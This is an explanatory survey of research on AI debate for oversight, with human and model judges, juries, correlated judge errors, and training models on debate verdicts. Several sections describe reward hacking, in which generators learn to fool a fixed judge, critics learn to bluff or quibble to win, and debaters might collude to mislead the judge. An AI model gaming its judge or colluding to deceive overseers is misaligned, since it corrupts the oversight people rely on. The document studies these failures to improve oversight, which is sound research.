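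Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after the debate about American policy, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

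### Models that already know most of the answers

The models started from much higher accuracy, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
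| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the loss for Gemma (p < .01) were statistically significant. Claude's loss came close (p = .068).

A judge who starts out mostly right has more to lose from a debate than one who starts out mostly wrong. If a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, l is the share of right answers that the judge gives up, and g is the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects, then

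accuracy after debate = a × (1 − l) + (1 − a) × g

| Judge | Right answers given up (l) | Wrong answers corrected (g) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Claude gave up right answers at no higher a rate than people did, but it started with far more of them. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched at the same rates, they would have fallen to about 81%. This estimate is rough because the few questions that an 85% accurate judge gets wrong are probably harder to correct. Still, the judges' different starting accuracies explain a good deal of the contrast in the paper's title. GPT-5.2 is the exception, because it kept nearly all its right answers and corrected many wrong ones.

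If the only goal were to label these 100 questions, a model would be a better choice than people. Even Claude was 21 points more accurate than people when both judged after a debate. But asking Gemini 3 Flash directly, without a debate, would have worked better than either, so we can learn little from this comparison about questions that the judge cannot already answer.

The small models had a simpler problem. They favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%, so its verdict depended on the order alone in at least 40% of debates. Discarding those verdicts would leave far fewer labels.

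The researchers instructed some models to hold the mistaken general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%, but Claude fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. None of them gained as much as the people with mistaken beliefs, who improved by 24 points. But a model instructed to hold a belief differs from a person who is sincerely mistaken. The researchers told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it met strong reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

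### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and others, chose judges for their prior beliefs about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

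Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The debaters could cite web pages, some reliable and some containing misinformation, but the judges had no access to these pages. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
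| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The study's figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges.

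The sceptics started almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views can't have had much effect on their answers to these particular claims. In the study of scientific topics, by contrast, a mistaken belief lowered initial accuracy by more than 40 points. The COVID-19 study is therefore good evidence that debate helps people with opposing views about equally, but weaker evidence that it corrects people whose views have led them to wrong answers.

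The debates and consultancies also had different sets of judges. All 68 people took part in the consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Better and more practised judges may account for part of debate's advantage.

### Equal accuracy, different labels

The COVID-19 study also had models judge the debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. The similar accuracy is some evidence that models could replace human judges, but GPT-4o agreed with the people only 67.9% of the time when it judged the same debates.

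If the human judge and GPT-4o are each right about 70% of the time and agree on 68% of cases, then in 100 cases both are right in about 54, both are wrong in about 14, and only one is right in the other 32. Replacing the human judge with GPT-4o would therefore leave the accuracy of the labels unchanged but reverse about a third of them. GPT-4o is right in slightly more than half of the cases that the human judge gets wrong.

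Models can match people more closely when the task is to rate the quality of an argument. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agree with human raters of debate speeches at least as well as the raters agree with each other. But a person can give a good speech for a false answer, so a model that has learned human taste in speeches may also have learned human weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output.

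GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when it was told to answer as one of the human participants and given that person's age, politics and opinions about COVID-19. It rose to 78.5% when the debaters also had the description. It is unclear why imitating people who were right 70% of the time would make a model more accurate than they were. In the study of scientific topics, models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as humans, so the effect may not be general.

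### Several judges on one debate

In theory, juries help because judges with different weaknesses can outvote each other's mistakes. To see how this works with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sorted participants after the experiment into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

| Rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
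|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Under the weighted rule, one judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two with a confidence of 40 each. Both gains were significant (p = .028), but the highest accuracy that people reached under any of the rules was 65.3%, which would still leave more than a third of the labels wrong. The gains come mainly from the debate rather than the voting. In the three conditions that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges at that level would reach about 63% by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

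Letting people talk to each other did not help either. Other participants discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A project that kept only confident verdicts would probably keep more labels after such a discussion, but those labels would be less reliable. When one person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

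The researchers also built panels of models. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold either the accurate or the mistaken general belief. Half of the panels had a mistaken majority, so accuracy was bound to start near 50%. After a debate, panels of three reached 53.8% by majority vote and 55.3% by weighted vote, and neither gain was significant. Panels of seven did no better. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, though part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted as wrong the 4% of panels that failed to agree.

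When uniform panels deliberated without having to agree, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they switched more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
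| Three judges drawn from various models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from various models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This would be worrying if it held generally, because debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. The correct judges had even been slightly more confident. But the difference in uniform panels was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and copies instructed to hold a false belief may have followed those instructions more persistently.

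Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, with deliberation raising the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). These judges differed in both their underlying model and the personal characteristics the researchers assigned them, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on judging whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. All ten possible panels of three from the top five judges were also tested, and they scored between 88.82% and 89.61%.

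If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right nearly 97% of the time. The panels were barely more accurate than single judges, which implies that their members made mostly the same mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. All five judges scored between 79.3% and 79.8% on one commonsense test, even though they could see the reference answers, and a faulty answer key would limit them all to about the same score. The task is also easier than judging a debate, since the judge only has to compare a solution with a known answer.

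Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

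The overlap varies with the models and the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies, and these are the models a labelling project would most want on its panel.

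People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people across three sets of questions. However, that study's answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer. The figures might be lower on questions with an independent key.

Shared errors matter even with one judge, if the judge has the same false beliefs as the model that proposed the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges often accept a wrong answer when they would have given it themselves, and that they particularly overrate models from their own company. Choosing a judge from a different company than the debaters should reduce this risk but probably wouldn't remove it, because models from different companies also make correlated errors.

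## What happens when models are trained on the verdicts

People can train a model on debate verdicts in two ways. They can store the verdicts as fixed labels and fine-tune the model on them after the debates are over. Or they can use each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model answers a question, a judge scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats, so the judge has to score whatever the model has learned to write.

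The second use, reinforcement learning, demands much more of the judge. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong solutions in general but accepts every one written in a certain style, which only 1% of wrong solutions have. If its verdicts are used as fixed labels, the judge accepts about 11% of wrong solutions, and the style hardly matters. In reinforcement learning, wrong solutions in that style are always rewarded, so the model uses the style more often. Once half of the wrong solutions have it, the judge accepts 55% of them. Most accuracy figures for debate, including those of Elasky and colleagues, come from verdicts that nobody had trained a model on, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the judge would be during such training.

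### Labels from a small model for a larger one

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested the first use in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They borrowed a design from Burns and others in which a small model stands in for the human labeller. The small model learns a task from true labels and then labels new questions, and a larger model learns from the small model's labels. The larger model is often more accurate than the small one, because it already has a good deal of knowledge about the task and the small model's random mistakes partly cancel out.

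Lang and colleagues added debates to this. Two copies of the larger model (14 billion parameters) debate for three turns whether a proposed answer is correct. The smaller model (7 billion parameters) is in effect a trained judge. It reads the question and the transcript both when it learns from true labels and when it labels new questions. Four such judges read four different debates on each question, and their average probability becomes the label. If they give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the label is 0.7.

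| Task | Small model | Larger model, labels without debate | Larger model, labels with debate | Larger model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences between chatbot replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

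Here, the performance gap is the difference in accuracy between the small model and the larger model trained on true labels. Debate raised the share of this gap recovered from 44% to 76% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ, from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA and from 35% to 70% on AnthropicHH. The gaps are only 2 to 4 points wide, so debate added between 0.6 and 1.1 points of accuracy. On AnthropicHH, even the model trained on true labels did no better than chance, so the 70% there means very little.

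Most of the gain came from using several debates per question. When a single small model read a single debate, the larger model was at most 0.2 points more accurate than without debates. Four small models that all read the same debate did slightly better, and having them read different debates added 0.4 to 0.8 points. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they pooled the verdicts of people who had each read a different transcript. With consultancy instead of debate, the larger model did roughly as well as it had without debates, although the consultants had one turn and the debaters had three.

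How much a model benefits from better labels may also depend on its size. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang et al., 2024) had proposed a similar combination a year earlier. In one of its tests, which involved no debate, averaging several small models raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. Of the three larger models that learned from these labels, the smallest gained 1.9 points, the middle one 1.2 and the largest nothing. All of them were versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so it is hard to know whether the pattern would hold for the models people want to supervise now.

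### Debaters trained to persuade

The first reinforcement-learning experiments used verdicts to train the debaters themselves. The AI company Anthropic (2023) started from versions of its model Claude 2 and questions from QuALITY. Each debater could read the story and wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. If the judge gave a debater's answer a probability of p, the debater's reward was

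ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

When the judge was 80% confident in one debater's answer, that debater gained 1.39 and the other lost 1.39. The arguments became more persuasive during training. The judge was also being trained on the true answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to assess arguments. But Anthropic found no clear sign that judges did better when the debaters were stronger. The improvement seems to have come from training the judge, which requires true labels.

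Arnesen and colleagues did find that trained debaters made the judge more accurate, by the 4 points described earlier, and no true answers entered the debaters' rewards. Whenever it was a debater's turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that debater at the end of all the debates that followed from it. Suppose one opening leads to final confidences of 70% and 60%, and the alternative leads to 50% and 40%. The averages are 65% and 45%, and training then pushes the model to prefer the first opening with probability

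1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (0.65 − 0.45))) = 80%

A wider difference between the two speeches would call for a stronger preference.

The debater won 31% of its rounds against other versions of itself before training and 67% after. It also quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training. A consultant given the same kind of training quoted 70% fewer words than before, though that trend was barely significant. Nearly everything the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

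Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. So some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge they had trained against, as one would expect from judge hacking. Training against an opponent may have prevented this in debate, since a baseless claim looks worse beside a well-supported one.

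These debaters still argued for whichever answer they were assigned. Better debates are useful to someone collecting labels, but they do not show whether a model trained on the verdicts will itself give better answers.

### A generator, a critic and eight votes

Google DeepMind tested training on a judge's verdicts in 2026. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the generator, solved a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, tried to show that the solution was wrong. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of new problems of this kind by itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

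The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Each has one final answer, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but kept out of the debate training.

Generator and critic both reason in private before writing anything that the judge can see. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times. If r is the share of votes that accept the solution, then

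generator's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

When six of the eight votes accept a solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If the critic writes a different critique of the same solution and only two votes accept the solution, that critique gets 0.75, and training makes the model more likely to write others like it. The generator learns in the same way from comparing solutions that most votes still accept after a critique with solutions that most votes reject.

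After training, Google DeepMind keeps only the generator's first solution. It compares the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who makes the best possible case regardless of the truth. On this view, the critic is allowed to lie as long as the solutions improve.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in two other ways. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, there was no judge, and the generator received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second roughly shows the best that training with a judge could achieve.

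They also needed to measure how well the judge was holding up. For this they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, FN the number of right ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right.

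Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 68 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Later in training, 75 are still right, but the generator has become more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but the MCC falls from 0.59 to 0.24. The generator's average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.96, although it solves no more problems. Google DeepMind counts a falling MCC during training as a sign of hacking.

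### Accuracy that holds

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | declines |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | levels off |

The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers.

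Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. The generator had learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to solving the problem. One of these appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step, and its MCC stayed stable for much longer.

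Two points of accuracy is a small gain. Google DeepMind estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate uses four training runs with a critic and three without.

What happens after the peak matters more in practice, because the researchers needed the answers to see the peak. On questions that nobody can answer, people would see the reward rising and keep training, and without a critic they would end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests.

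Some of this stability may be due to slower learning, which could also have postponed hacking. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A run at the lower rate without a critic would help to separate the effect of slower learning from that of the critic. After about 40% of the steps, neither generators nor critics consistently beat slightly earlier versions, which is some evidence that the debate had stabilised and was not just developing more slowly.

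Google DeepMind also tried starting with a generator instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. This is only partly reassuring, because a model instructed to be wrong has no incentive to keep giving wrong answers. The researchers call this a relatively mild test compared with misbehaviour that a model has learned.

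All of these results come from mathematics problems with checkable final answers, as do most reinforcement-learning results on debate that measure the accuracy of a model's own answers. Plausible but bad arguments may be much harder to recognise in tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research or questions of value. Google DeepMind suggests testing debate on these tasks by training with small models and scoring the results with a much stronger judge, using its verdicts in place of known correct answers.

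Scoring by the final answer has a drawback even in mathematics. The answer may still be right when the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, so the judge has to work out the answer independently. This loses one of the expected advantages of debate, that the judge only has to check a single disputed step.

### When the critic wins too often

A critic gets no reward when all the votes go to the generator, so it has no incentive to concede that a solution is right. Google DeepMind instructed most of its critics to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded. Some late critiques identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem or relied on emphatic language.

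In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The generator has nothing to learn from when a right solution and a wrong one both get no votes, because both earn 0. The researchers got their main results by penalising critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

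Explaining a subtle error may take more than the 150 words allowed. If so, the judge accepts the flawed solution, and the generator learns to make more errors that are hard to explain briefly. This would systematically bias the verdicts, and the bias would not show up in the accuracy of short critiques on school mathematics.

Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using a generator, a critic and a weaker judge on mathematics problems. The generator's solutions also became more accurate. With the weakest judge they tested, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training with true answers. However, the critics learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not anything was wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

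Accuracy could rise despite this because the training compared different solutions to the same problem. If right solutions get one vote in eight and wrong ones get none, the right ones still score higher. A model could therefore improve while the verdicts become almost useless as labels. That might be acceptable if only the trained model is needed, but not if the verdicts are to be stored.

Google DeepMind points to several differences between the two experiments. Wells and others used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training, and their judging task also left little room for improvement. Google DeepMind thinks this is why Wells and others limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which weakened it artificially. Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of their parameters. Its generator and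 critic both had a lot of room to improve.

These differences may well matter, but neither team varied them one at a time. The length of the critiques could be just as important. Critics in the experiment by Wells and others could write several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's critics dominated the judge when they could write at length. The two teams largely agree on how an unrestrained critic affects a weak judge.

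In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a less encouraging result on a different kind of task. They used reinforcement learning to train language models in a prover-estimator game, on questions with checkable answers about long texts. The agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that gradient-based training does not reliably find. This does not contradict the proof for prover-estimator debate, which shows only that good strategies exist.

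### Whether the critic needs training

If training the critic to win causes the trouble, one option is not to train it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied this option in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). It applied best-of-N selection to both solutions and critiques, without updating any model. Choosing the best of more samples imitates more training, and the number of samples can differ between solutions and critiques.

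For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. If k is a solution's rank by the judge's score, with 50 for the highest, then the probability that the best of n random draws is that solution is

(k ÷ 50)^n − ((k − 1) ÷ 50)^n

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, selects critiques that hurt the solution most.

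The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. With no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming problems, even though the solutions won more often. The same selection raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1's visual puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic stopped accuracy from falling on the programming problems and also reduced hacking on formal mathematical proofs. But selecting the most damaging critiques instead of random ones barely changed the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

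A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the rebuttals for persuasiveness again didn't seem to matter. Giving the generator more room to think did not explain the gains on code and puzzles, but on the proofs it worked better than debate.

Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion and considers it essential to train the critic and generator together. In its preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

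The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning discovers tricks that selection cannot. Selecting from 50 solutions can only pick out a trick that the untrained model already uses occasionally, and nothing carries over from one question to the next. In training, a trick that works on one problem spreads to others. When Google DeepMind used only a fifth of its training problems, the generator overfitted, but what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics it learned. A critic that is never updated may catch the first tricks but miss later ones.

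That remains a guess. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 questions, and the group says it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. Its debaters also could not reason in private, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws and withdraw them before it found a real one. By then, the judge had little reason to believe it.

Google DeepMind found one limit on what better critics can do. It first rewarded a critic for saying whether solutions were right, based on the true answers, and the critic learned to do this fairly well. When it instead rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, progress was slow. The model could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it could convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

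### How the judge's quality affects hacking

Google DeepMind weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, hacking began very quickly. Adding a critique helped, and letting the generator reply helped more. When the generator could reply, training with the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

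The normal judge had gained nothing from the extra round in earlier tests. Rebuttals also added little in many experiments without training, because the judges could often settle the question without them. The rebuttals themselves were not very good. Critics bluffed and generators answered with more forceful language, but the judge somehow still paid closer attention to the mathematics.

It is tempting to conclude that hacking depends on how far the model is ahead of its judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this with small models and grade-school mathematics. There was no critic. The judges saw only a problem and a solution, and most were larger than the model in training. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps of training with three judges from one family:

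| Size of judge | Chance of scoring a right solution above a wrong one, at the start | Solutions accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 89% | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The worst judge ended up accepting everything, while the model lost most of its mathematical ability. The best judge did not harm the model or detectably improve it, but using true answers as the reward did not detectably improve it either. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points from true answers but did not detectably improve with any judge.

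Wang measures how far a judge has been fooled by

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) ÷ (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts now. The best judge in the table went from 16% to 47%, so its fooled fraction was 0.37. For the worst judge it was 0.98.

Across 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges were fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). The relative size of the two models was a poor guide to how quickly the judge was fooled. A judge about six times as large as its model reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while a better judge about five times as large as its model took 90. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model being trained, so the experiment provides little evidence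 about judges that are far weaker than the models they oversee.

The most practical finding for someone choosing a judge may be that they cannot rely on size alone. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended with fooled fractions between 0.37 and 0.85. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were ordinary. In one, every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

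### What debaters can learn from a verdict

The theory behind debate is mostly about who would win if both debaters already knew how the judge decides. In training, they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat this as a learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. A proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions and debates each answer with a responder. Both see each verdict but never the true answer, and performance is measured by the total number of wrong answers the proposer gives.

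In one example, the same question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. One is decisive, meaning that the judge gives the true answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the other, the responder's reply determines the verdict. The proposer knows neither the answer nor which argument is decisive, so it picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps using it until it loses.

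If the responder always contests the answer, the proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right answer with the decisive argument, and then never loses again. But the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the responder lets indecisive arguments pass, a proposer that starts this way wins every round and never corrects its answer. The responder might behave like this if training judged it only by its worst case, because against a perfect proposer it would lose every round whatever it did. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose penalising a responder only for rounds that it could have won.

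Even with that correction, opposition can hinder learning. In another constructed example, opposed debaters can be wrong on half of the questions however long they train, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. A right answer may lose there because the proposer cannot know which argument the judge needs to hear, and it then receives the same verdict as a false one. Cooperating debaters can use what they already know about the possible answers without worrying about who wins.

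One weakness of cooperation as a safety method is that it assumes both debaters want the judge to reach the truth. Google DeepMind warns that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, and it relies on training them as opponents to discourage this.

Lechner and colleagues also ask what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that, with a perfect judge, cooperating debaters need at most d wrong answers to learn a task. If the judge then gives k false verdicts, there are tasks on which the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to

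k × d

no matter how they learn. In ordinary learning from labels, k false labels lead to about k wrong answers plus a remainder that matters less and less as k grows. With d at 5 and a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates, the model's error rate could therefore settle at some multiple of 5%, where ordinary labels with the same error rate would bring it close to 1%.

This is a worst case, and nobody has measured whether it occurs with language models. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that keeps the expected number of wrong answers below 16 × k × d, which limits the damage from false verdicts, at least when the debaters cooperate.
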